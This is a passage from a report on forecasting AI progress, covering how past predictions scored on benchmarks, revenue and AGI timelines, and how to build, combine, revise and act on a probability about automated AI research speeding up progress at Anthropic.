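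Many of the same researchers expected AGI soon. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that matches a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, including ones it was not trained for. In the poll, 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five years.

Going by the percentages, 54 of the 103 researchers thought a fundamental breakthrough was necessary, 45 expected AGI within five years but did not think it existed yet, and another 23 thought it already existed. If none of those 23 thought AGI still needed a breakthrough, the 54 and the 45 both belong to the remaining 80 people, so at least 19 must be in both groups. Nearly a fifth of the sample therefore appears to expect a fundamental breakthrough within five years. A question about dates alone would not have distinguished them from people who expect current methods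 to produce AGI in that time.

The poll is small, so even if the 103 respondents were a random sample, the margin of error on the 52.4% would be about ten points either way. "Fundamental breakthrough" is also vague, because one researcher might count lasting memory as a breakthrough and another as ordinary engineering.

A better survey would name candidates for the next wave, such as learning after deployment or reinforcement learning on hard-to-check work. It would ask how likely each is to produce a specific result by a given date. For learning after deployment, the result could be a model that steadily improves at one company's work without a new release. Respondents could also estimate when AGI would arrive with and without that result. If the two dates were far apart, forecasters would know to watch for that development.

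## Scoring past forecasts

People who forecast the next wave have usually made earlier forecasts, and some of those can now be checked. The results can show whether forecasters tend to expect progress too early or too late. But the record is short, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of forecasts with known outcomes among the field's main weaknesses.

Anyone can compare a predicted score or date with the real one. Probabilities need a scoring rule, and the usual one is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability p and the outcome o:

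Brier score = (p − o)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. Forecasters can expect the best score when they report the probability they actually believe. If the chance really is 80%, a forecaster who says so will average 0.16 over many such questions, while one who exaggerates to 100% will average 0.20.

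### Early forecasts

In 1965 Herbert Simon, who helped build the Logic Theorist, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can. Two years later Marvin Minsky, a founder of MIT's AI laboratory, wrote that within a generation researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence. Both forecasts were far too early, and people still quote them as evidence that AI researchers always promise too much.

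Most of their colleagues were more cautious. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* describes a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near the field. According to *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, one expected human-level AI within 10 years, 16 chose 20 years, 20 chose 50 years and 26 chose more than 50. Only 17 of these 63 people were nearly as optimistic as Simon. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* points out that almost three quarters of the answers had not been proved wrong four decades later. The 50-year answers ran out in 2022, which leaves 26 that could still be right.

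Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, examined 257 predictions about AI published since 1950. They found 95 that dated the arrival of human-level AI and reduced each to a single year, for instance by taking the midpoint of a range. The years were often half a century apart. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert. They concluded that the two groups were indistinguishable. They also found little support for the theory that people expect AI to arrive just before they die.

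The two researchers accept that their comparison of experts with non-experts rests on a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that they apparently misread a spreadsheet column. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it, so Ray Kurzweil, I. J. Good and several others appear in both groups. Armstrong later sorted the predictions by the kind of person who made them. AGI researchers put AGI 10 to 25 years away in 54% of their predictions, compared with 27% for other AI researchers. We therefore can't tell from the data whether expertise makes a forecast more accurate, but people who choose to work on AGI seem to expect it sooner.

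Published forecasts are also biased toward early dates, because a prediction of AI in ten years makes a better story than one of AI in eighty. In *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015), AI Impacts guessed that the median date is less than a decade earlier in volunteered public statements than in surveys, and that asking groups selected for optimism makes it about two decades earlier. These guesses are rough, but biases of that size could explain much of the field's reputation for overconfidence.

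### Predicting test scores a year ahead

Armstrong and Sotala argue that experts predict best when they quickly find out whether they were right. Nobody gets that feedback on forecasts of human-level AI, but forecasters can get it within a year by predicting benchmark scores.

In August 2021, Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt's research group set up a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Participants predicted the best score on each of four benchmarks as of 30 June in each of the next four years, with $5,000 in prizes per benchmark. For 2025, the website AI Digest surveyed 421 people, mostly followers of its work, about AI progress that year. About half expected machines to do every task better than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses the survey responses.

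| Benchmark | What it tests | Median or combined forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Contest, for June 2022** | | | |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Exam knowledge | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in video | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 robust accuracy | Recognising pictures altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |
| **Survey, for the end of 2025** | | | |
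| Cybench | Hacking competitions | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software faults | 88% | 80.9% |
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning research tasks (human expert = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The contest's forecasters did badly on MATH and MMLU, where the outcomes fell outside their 90% intervals. The MATH result depended heavily on timing. Google published its Minerva model, which scored 50.3%, on the day the forecasts came due. The previous record was about 7%, so a day earlier the same forecast would have been too high. Another group, the experienced forecasters of Samotsvety, had given only about a one in four chance that the best system would score above 50.3% even by 2026.

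Steinhardt admitted that he had expected even less progress, and entered his own forecasts for the following year. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the outcomes fell near the middle of his predicted ranges, at the 41st percentile for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. The combined forecast on Metaculus did about as well. Hypermind's forecast for MMLU was too low again, with a median of 72.5%, although Steinhardt had calculated that combining two already published methods would give about 74%. He had made his forecasts by listing specific improvements researchers could make and estimating how much each would add.

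The 2025 survey's forecasts were fairly accurate on benchmarks. The largest benchmark error was on Cybench, which tests hacking, partly because some participants thought companies would avoid reporting high scores. The forecasts were less accurate on revenue and public opinion. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Many participants had assumed that revenue would double or triple, and it grew almost fivefold. Participants also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

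### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists in 2022. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the first 38 of its 172 questions. On AI, it gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened:

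| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Best score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Best score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On the Olympiad question alone, the Brier scores are 0.84 for the specialists and 0.95 for the superforecasters, close to the worst possible score of 1. Both groups underestimated the pace of AI progress on all four questions.

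Both groups were too optimistic about some other technologies. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and specialists expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters predicted that machines would capture 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and specialists predicted 600,000, but the machines captured 10,000. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

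Simple rules that extended the current trend or predicted no change did at least as well as typical participants. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, where such rules are hard to beat. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts greatly improved accuracy, but not enough to show an advantage over extending the trend. This is a good reason to calculate the trend before asking people for forecasts.

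### LEAP's forecasts for the end of 2026

LEAP, the institute's later monthly panel, asked about several measures that have already passed the levels predicted for the end of 2026. Todd, a member, compared the panel's forecasts and his own with the figures available in October.

Todd had predicted a best score on FrontierMath of 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was faster progress than most of the panel predicted. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025, in line with Epoch AI's 40.7%, and had reached 94% by September 2026. Epoch corrected many of the problems between those dates, so part of the rise may come from a fairer test, but Todd's forecast for 2026 was too low even before the corrections.

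On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems, the sources agree that the panel underestimated progress but report different scores. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted a score of 14% on the hard problems for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025. Todd reports that the best score at the end of 2025 was 53%.

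The test is so small that a few problems could explain the gap. According to a reader's comment on the institute's article, the relevant set had 15 hard problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five of them. Eight correct answers would give 53%, though Todd's figure may come from a different set. With 15 problems, the 95% confidence interval around a score of 33% runs from about 12% to 62%. The same reader notes that the four best earlier models had each solved only one problem, but together they had solved three. GPT-5.2's improvement over the earlier models' combined result was therefore smaller than the individual scores suggest.

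Most panellists expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach 3 hours by the end of 2026, and Todd says it did so in April. He had predicted 6 hours. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, but the total was already $100 billion in July. Revenue is a useful check on benchmarks because customers have to find the models worth paying for, but it can grow quickly without much effect on the wider economy.

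Three of Todd's formal forecasts stayed within his stated ranges, and two were much too slow. He also predicted that frontier companies' revenue would be $225 billion at the end of 2026, which may prove too high.

### Mathematics

The largest miss was on famous open problems. According to Todd, the median estimate in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey was that AI would solve an unsolved problem like the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. Assuming a constant yearly chance, a median thirty years away implies only about a 4.5% chance of a solution within two years.

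The scoring rules determine whether 2026 counts as the year AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute has not validated any of the year's claims. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof relies on an outside force acting on the fluid, and a human mathematician chose the approach behind the Riemann proof. A strict judge could still say that AI has not solved one of these problems alone.

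The LEAP question is easier to settle because it also counts substantial assistance. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that the median expert gave a 60% probability by 2040. If the Riemann proof qualifies, that forecast gets a respectable Brier score of 0.16. The proof came about fourteen years before the deadline, but the Brier score doesn't account for how early an event happens. Todd gave a 7% chance by December 2027, which would score 0.86.

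In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann Hypothesis to illustrate why insight is harder to predict than progress through steady work. Because the problem was old, they thought a solution was probably not close. A forecaster following the trend in FrontierMath scores would have had some warning that AI was getting better at mathematics, but could not have told which famous problem would be solved, or when. Todd had expected a larger gap between AI's ability to answer hard questions with known answers and its ability to have new ideas.

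### Forecasts that were too fast

The best-known recent forecasts that overestimated the speed of AI progress come from company leaders. In March 2025 Dario Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months, and nearly all of it within a year. Anthropic put the AI-written share of its own merged code at more than 80% in May 2026, and few companies rely on AI as heavily. Amodei was therefore wrong about the date for programming in general, but much closer than someone who expected little change.

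Todd suggests that when a company leader predicts something in six months, we should expect it in six to eighteen. This works as a rough guide for software, but it would have failed badly for self-driving cars. Ford announced in 2016 that it would mass-produce a car without a steering wheel for ride services by 2021, but it never did. Elon Musk predicted in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020, but Tesla didn't begin its robotaxi service until 2025.

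A driving system has to handle rare dangerous situations almost without error, and a company also needs permits, vehicles and insurance. These obstacles don't slow progress on benchmarks. The forecasts in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), which come from the first AI Impacts survey, have a similarly mixed record. Respondents expected AI to outperform people at translation by 2024, at high-school essays by 2026 and at driving trucks by 2027. Language models reached roughly the first two levels on time or early, but the truck forecast looks much less likely to come true.

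Predictions of sudden economic change have also been premature. In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the first AI agents might join the workforce that year and materially change what companies produce. Most executives surveyed since then have seen no effect on productivity. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

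Predictions of a financial crash can also be too early. Transformer's *Nine AI predictions for 2026* expected the AI bubble to deflate or burst that year. OpenAI was then reportedly raising money at a valuation of $830 billion, and by November the figure was $1.25 trillion. A crash could still come, but an investor who acted on the prediction in January would have missed a large rise.

### Claims that progress had stalled

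In November 2024, several news organisations reported that the next large models at OpenAI and its rivals were improving less than their developers had hoped. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. Many commentators concluded that AI was "hitting a wall".

OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 a few weeks later. By the figures in Epoch AI's review, the record on FrontierMath rose from 2% before o3 to 24% after it, and the record on SWE-bench Verified rose from 55% to about 72%. The narrower claim about pretraining had some truth in it, but it was a mistake to assume that AI progress as a whole would stop when one method slowed, especially since o1-preview had already been available for two months.

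Talk of an AI slowdown returned in 2025 and, according to Transformer, dominated the year. Transformer predicted that such talk would be over by the end of 2026. The S-curve forecast of a plateau in time horizons has also found little support so far. This record does not rule out a future stall, but a forecaster who predicts one should explain why developers will not find another source of progress.

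### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is unusually easy to score because its authors attached dates and quantities to a detailed story. The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario in early 2026 and found that measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. It later raised the figure to about 75%, and by October Todd was giving a range of 70% to 90%. The pace can be turned into a delay:

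actual wait = predicted wait / pace

The scenario has AI outperform the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would take 35 months, until March 2028. At 90%, it would happen in May 2027. These dates assume that later events slip by the same proportion as earlier ones, which is doubtful because the later events depend on AI speeding up its own development.

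The scenario was too fast in some respects, but it underestimated revenue. It gave the largest AI company an annualised revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Todd points out that the scenario described the single course of events its authors thought most likely, while their median dates were later. Those medians could therefore be well judged even if the scenario runs somewhat ahead of reality.

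### Scoring predictions for 2026

Understanding AI's *17 predictions for AI in 2026* gives a probability for every prediction, so readers can check whether the authors' confidence was justified as well as whether they were right. By early December, four of the first seven predictions had almost certainly come true or were likely to.

| Prediction | Stated chance | Evidence so far | Brier score if right |
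|---|---|---|---|
| Five technology companies make more than $500 billion of capital investments | 75% | Four of them planned about $725 billion, by a count in Tom's Hardware | 0.06 |
| OpenAI earns $30 billion and Anthropic $15 billion in the year | 80% | Combined annualised revenue passed $100 billion by July | 0.04 |
| US GDP grows by less than 3.5% in the year to the third quarter | 90% | Todd saw no large effect of AI on GDP by October | 0.01 |
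| AI causes no catastrophe | 90% | None by early December | 0.01 |

If all four predictions hold, their average Brier score is 0.03, which looks excellent but is weak evidence of skill. If the stated probabilities were exactly right and the events were independent, the chance of all four coming true was 49%. The two predictions at 90% were also easy. Testing whether forecasters are well calibrated, so that events they call 90% likely happen nine times in ten, requires dozens of predictions at each probability level.

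A fifth prediction gave a 55% chance that AI would complete 20-hour software tasks half the time. METR's interval for Claude Mythos Preview runs from well below 20 hours to well above it, so the old task suite can't show whether the prediction was right. It will score 0.20 if right and 0.30 if wrong. Two other predictions, on the length of context windows and the end of a legal "free-for-all", need a judge to decide what counts.

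### How large a correction the record supports

The fairest evidence comes from forecasts that share a fixed deadline. In the contest, the 2025 survey and the 2022 tournament, AI did better than forecast on 11 of 13 measures, although the forecasts for two of the 11 were almost exact. These results are not fully independent, because MATH and MMLU appear in both the contest and the tournament, and one new method can improve many scores at once. Even so, forecasters have clearly tended to underestimate progress on test scores.

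Part of the reason is that small gains at low percentages are easy to underestimate. Todd says he had not fully appreciated that going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is about as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. On the logistic curve from earlier in the report, the first step is 0.71 units of capability and the second is 0.81, while going from 10% to 12% is only 0.20. He had also set his forecasts about halfway between the faster trend since 2024 and the slower one before it, and the faster trend continued.

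Checking forecasts before their deadline biases the results. A prediction that AI will reach some score by 2030 can be proved too slow in 2026, if AI reaches the score by then, but it can't be proved too fast until 2030. The early results from LEAP therefore exaggerate how much its members underestimated progress. Forecasts of AGI have the opposite bias, because until AGI arrives, only forecasts that expected it too soon can be proved wrong.

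The tournament provides a rough estimate of the correction. Its specialists assigned an average probability of about 25% to the four AI outcomes. If that means the chance of a result at least as good, the outcomes fell near the 75th percentile of their forecasts. A reader could therefore take a panel's 75th percentile as the central estimate for a future test score, and the year by which the panel gives a 25% chance as the central estimate for a date. Applying the full correction to the forecast by LEAP's experts would move the central estimate for AGI from 2050 to 2039, still assuming, as they did, that it arrives this century.

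I would not apply it in full there.

The full correction is too large for AGI, because AGI also depends on jobs and physical or organisational obstacles, where forecasters have often expected change too soon. Half the correction, about five years, is easier to defend, though choosing that size is a judgement.

Forecasters who have already learned from their mistakes need less correction. Steinhardt's second set of forecasts and most of the 2025 survey's benchmark medians needed hardly any. Adjusting the dates forecast by people who revised their views in November 2026 would probably count the same evidence twice. For company leaders' claims about software, past results justify assuming a wait up to three times as long as stated. For robots and vehicles, even that may be too short.

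## Putting a forecast together and revising it

Many past AI forecasts are hard to score because nobody wrote down what would count as correct. Suppose that in December 2026 a forecaster wants to estimate the chance that automated AI research will bring a new wave by the end of 2028. Her probabilities are illustrative unless they come from a named source.

### Writing a question that someone can settle

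"Will AI start to improve itself?" is a poor question, because two people could watch the same events and give different answers. This has already happened with a much more careful definition, that of "dramatic acceleration" in Anthropic's safety policy. As Cotra (2026) describes it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the cause must plausibly be AI rather than extra compute or other inputs.

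In its autumn 2026 stock-market filing, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who had read only the public version of METR's November report, thought Anthropic had already met it. Some of this disagreement is about facts, but the words "expect", "sustained" and "plausibly" also leave a lot to judgement.

The forecaster asks instead whether Anthropic's models will improve at least four times as fast over some 12-month period as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. She adds these terms:

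- The measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, including unreleased models.
- The 12 months must end by 31 December 2028.
- METR is the judge, and its central estimate decides the answer. If METR has published none by 30 June 2029, Epoch AI applies the same test to Anthropic's public models.
- Deliberate slowdowns count. If Anthropic misses the threshold because it chose to slow down, the answer is no.

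The words "central estimate" matter because METR's estimates come with wide ranges. Without those words, people would disagree about whether a future estimate of "three, but possibly five" matched the forecast.

The question leaves out the cause of the speed-up because Anthropic redacted most of METR's evidence about causes and might do so again. Leaving it out makes the question easier to settle, but a new method that people invented without AI could also make the answer yes.

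She could have assumed that nobody slows down, as the AI Futures Project does, but then someone would have to decide whether a slowdown had happened. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and that nobody outside the company had seen the original date. Including slowdowns in the forecast avoids this problem, but her probability then has to allow for them.

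### Combining the estimates

She begins with a base rate of 35%, the chance of a new wave within two years if three have started since 2012. This base rate is an imperfect match for her forecast, because a new wave might not make progress four times as fast.

Her second estimate comes from the trend. Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled in a year, and another doubling would reach the threshold. She puts the chance of that at 70% without a slowdown and 30% with one. With a 25% chance of a slowdown, the overall probability is 0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 30%, or 60%.

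Cotra does not go higher because she expects the second doubling to be much harder than the first. She estimates that software must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. If researchers' labour and compute for experiments matter equally, doubling the pace takes roughly six to nine times as much labour, and quadrupling it takes about 30 to 50 times as much.

Her third estimate is 45%, from a panel of experts. To combine the three, she converts each probability p into log-odds:

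log-odds = log(p / (1 − p))

| Estimate | Probability | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 35% | −0.62 |
| Trend | 60% | 0.41 |
| Experts | 45% | −0.20 |
| Average | 47% | −0.14 |

The ordinary average of the three probabilities is also 47%, so the choice of method makes no practical difference here. It matters more when someone is nearly certain. If one person says 50% and another says 1%, the ordinary average is 25.5%, and it hardly moves if the second person changes to 0.1%. But 0.1% is a much stronger claim, because it raises the odds against from 99 to 1 to 999 to 1. Averaging log-odds gives 9% in the first case and 3% in the second. The drawback is that one careless answer close to zero can dominate the result.

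In *Combining Multiple Probability Predictions Using a Simple Logit Model* (2014), Ville Satopää and colleagues tested a version of this method on more than 1,300 people's forecasts of 69 geopolitical events, and it beat several common alternatives. Their version also moves the average further from 50%, because people who each know something different know more as a group than their average forecast reflects. This adjustment is harder to justify for AI, where most forecasters rely on the same few measurements.

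#### Weights

Equal weights are a sensible default. Robert Clemen's review *Combining Forecasts* (1989) found that simple averages often do as well as more elaborate combinations. Sarma and colleagues cite research from forecasting tournaments in which giving more weight to people with good track records substantially improved accuracy. But they consider applying such weights to long-range questions an open problem, and they know of no evidence on whether AI researchers or superforecasters deserve more weight on AGI.

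In this example, the weights matter less than the inputs. Doubling the weight on the trend raises the combined forecast from 47% to 50%. Replacing the base rate of 35% with 20%, which is easy to defend, lowers it to 40%.

#### Overlapping evidence

Suppose the forecaster then finds three well-known people who each say 75% after reading METR's report. If she adds them as three more estimates, her forecast rises to 62%. If she averages them into one estimate first, it rises to 54%. Even 54% is too high if they relied mainly on the report, because her trend estimate already uses it.

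Overlap can also be hard to see. Cotra calculates that AI may be making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive, close to the 12-fold gain staff reported. But she derived her figure from METR's doubling, so it is not a second measurement of the company's pace.

### The chance of at least one wave

A forecaster who cares about any new wave needs to combine several candidates. Suppose she gives these chances of a clear result by the end of 2028:

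- Learning after deployment: 20%
- Original discovery in experimental science: 15%
- Capable household or factory robots: 10%
- Reinforcement learning on hard-to-check work: 25%

If the four are independent, she multiplies the chances that each one fails to arrive:

1 − 0.80 × 0.85 × 0.90 × 0.75 = 54%

The candidates are probably not independent, because faster AI research would make all of them more likely, while a shortage of chips or money would make them all less likely. Suppose conditions for AI research are equally likely to be good or bad, and that good conditions multiply each candidate's chance by 1.5 while bad ones halve it. Each candidate's overall chance stays the same. The chance of at least one is 71% in good conditions and 31% in bad ones, which averages to 51%.

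With a stronger link, where good conditions double each chance and bad ones reduce it to zero, the total falls to 42%. It cannot fall below 25%, the chance of the most likely candidate. Dependence lowers the total because successes cluster, so some futures have several waves and more futures have none. If success with one candidate instead drew researchers away from the others, the total could be higher than 54%, up to 70%.

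The base rate is a useful check on this sum. People who list candidates one at a time often give each a reasonable-sounding chance without noticing how high the total is. Here even the 42% is above the 35% base rate, so the forecaster should be able to explain why waves would now come more often than they have since 2012.

### Revising on new evidence

When new evidence arrives, the forecaster asks how much more likely it would be if the answer to her question were going to be yes. This ratio multiplies the odds:

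new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if yes / chance of the evidence if no)

Before rounding, her forecast is 46.6%, or odds of 0.87 to 1. An observation that is three times as likely if the wave is coming as if it isn't raises the odds to 2.61 to 1, a probability of about 72%.

The absence of expected evidence also counts. Forecasters who revise only when something happens will give too much weight to events that make news. Suppose the observation had a 60% chance of appearing by June if the wave was coming and a 20% chance if it was not. The chance of not seeing it by June was then 40% if the wave was coming and 80% if it was not. If June passes without it, the odds that the wave is coming halve, and her forecast should fall to about 30%.

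Informative evidence is rarer than it seems. Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test whether their index could detect a doubling in the pace of progress. With moderate noise, it usually detected the doubling within two to three months, but it also raised false alarms in 38% of the simulations with no acceleration. Even if the test never missed a real doubling, an alarm would be only 2.6 times (1/0.38) as likely with a doubling as without one.

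On real data, the same test measured the April 2024 acceleration as a 1.95-fold speed-up, just short of the twofold increase required for an alarm. A forecaster who looked only for the alarm would have missed strong evidence, so it is better to record the measured speed-up than only whether it passed a threshold.

Staff surveys should get a much smaller likelihood ratio. Todd reports that in February Anthropic's researchers put their median productivity gain from Claude Opus 4.6 at twofold, and that the average for Mythos was fourfold. Employees will probably report higher figures for each new model whether or not the company's pace is about to double again. If a further rise in those figures is 90% likely when the pace is about to double and 70% likely when it isn't, seeing one moves her forecast only from 47% to 53%.

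Several accounts of one event count as one observation. If she tripled her odds for METR's next report and tripled them again for an article about that report, she would reach 89% instead of 72%.

### What to watch in 2027

She should decide what would change her mind before the news comes, when she has less reason to explain it away. These observations bear on her question about Anthropic:

| Observation | Would raise the forecast | Would lower the forecast |
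|---|---|---|
| METR measures Anthropic's pace again | A pace well above two, with research compute growing no faster than before | A pace of two or less, or a rise that extra compute explains |
| Anthropic publishes its own analysis | Support for METR's estimate, with evidence that AI is the cause | A smaller speed-up, or one that comes mostly from other causes |
| Other developers measure their pace | Similar speed-ups at OpenAI or Google | Little change despite heavy use of similar tools |
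| AI leads more than half of a company's research | The company's pace rises along with the share | The share rises but the pace does not |
| Models do research work that calls for judgement | METR's staff use evaluations that models designed | METR's staff still find such evaluations useless |
| Companies or governments delay development | Anthropic starts pretraining in January as planned | More postponements, or a law that requires long waits |

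A second METR measurement would be most informative, because it would use the same measure as the question. Anthropic's promised analysis should come sooner and, according to ETV Bharat, will cover where the company stands relative to its own safety policy.

Sarma and colleagues suggest that people with long timelines should reconsider if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. They also warn that more automation might be needed just to maintain the current pace as research gets harder. A rising share of automated research is therefore weak evidence for shorter timelines unless progress also speeds up.

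Delays could greatly affect the forecast. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to build the next one, and wants Congress to make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days. The Indian Express reports that three of Anthropic's unreleased models finished training between July and October, about one every six weeks. At that rate, a two-week wait takes up a third of the time between models. With a 60-day wait, the next model would be finished before researchers could use the previous one. They could still work with older models, so progress would slow but not stop.

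### Checking the forecast

Forecasters should compare their forecasts with a simple extension of the trend, which is harder to beat than it looks. Ho and colleagues took the trend in the leading models' scores and extended it forward from the start of September 2024. Their projection was only slightly below the actual scores over the next year, although a line drawn just from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much worse.

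The answer to the Anthropic question is no if the pace stays at about twice the old rate, but probably yes if the speed-up itself keeps growing. Cotra calculates that naively extrapolating a growing speed-up leads to superintelligence within a year. A forecaster who gives 47% is very unsure which pattern will hold, and that uncertainty is worth recording as the main reason for the number.

The record should also include the date, the exact question, the three inputs and every later revision. The forecaster can then calculate a Brier score for each probability and average the scores, weighted by how long she held each one. If she stays at 47% for six months and at 72% for the other eighteen, and the answer is yes, she scores 0.13. Scoring only her final forecast would give 0.08, because it would leave out the six months at 47%.

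One result cannot show whether her method works, because a forecast of 47% gets a middling score whether or not the event happens. Sarma and colleagues recommend forecasting milestones 6 to 24 months away, which give feedback sooner. She could also forecast whether METR will publish an estimate above 2.5 by the end of 2027, and whether OpenAI will report a doubling of its own pace.

Forecasts can also change what they predict. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals, which chipmakers adopted as a target. A forecast of dangerous acceleration could instead make that acceleration less likely by persuading Congress to require waits. The answer to her question might then be no, partly because people had believed the warning.

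### From a probability to a decision

The right response to a 47% chance depends on what it costs to prepare and what preparation would save. If preparing costs C and prevents a loss of L should the wave come, it is worth doing when

p > C / L

Suppose a security agency can spend $10 million to prevent a loss of $100 million. It should do so if the probability of the loss is above 10%. A company that would have to spend $60 million to prevent the same loss should wait until the probability passes 60%. Only the agency should prepare at 47%, but both should at 72%.

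The agency and the company can disagree about what to do while using the same forecast. If the agency publicly raised its forecast from 47% to 80% because being caught unprepared would be terrible, the company might rely on that number and spend its money too soon. L already accounts for the size of the loss, so raising the probability p as well would count it twice.

Both harms are easy to misjudge. Sarma and colleagues note that the harm from preparing too late is vivid and traceable to a decision. The harm from preparing too early, such as rules that favour large companies or research that nobody starts, is spread out and harder to see. They also warn that almost any precaution looks worthwhile if L is a large enough catastrophe. They favour measures that would be useful no matter when advanced AI arrives, such as hiring technical experts and building the capacity to test models.

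The time needed to prepare also matters. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that Anthropic plans to make its models harder to steal and monitor its own AI development more closely by the time AI doubles the pace of that development. If this work takes a year, the company has to start while the doubling is still uncertain. Similarly, a government can wait for job losses before it pays for retraining, but Sarma and colleagues point out that setting up the programmes takes years of legislative and administrative work.
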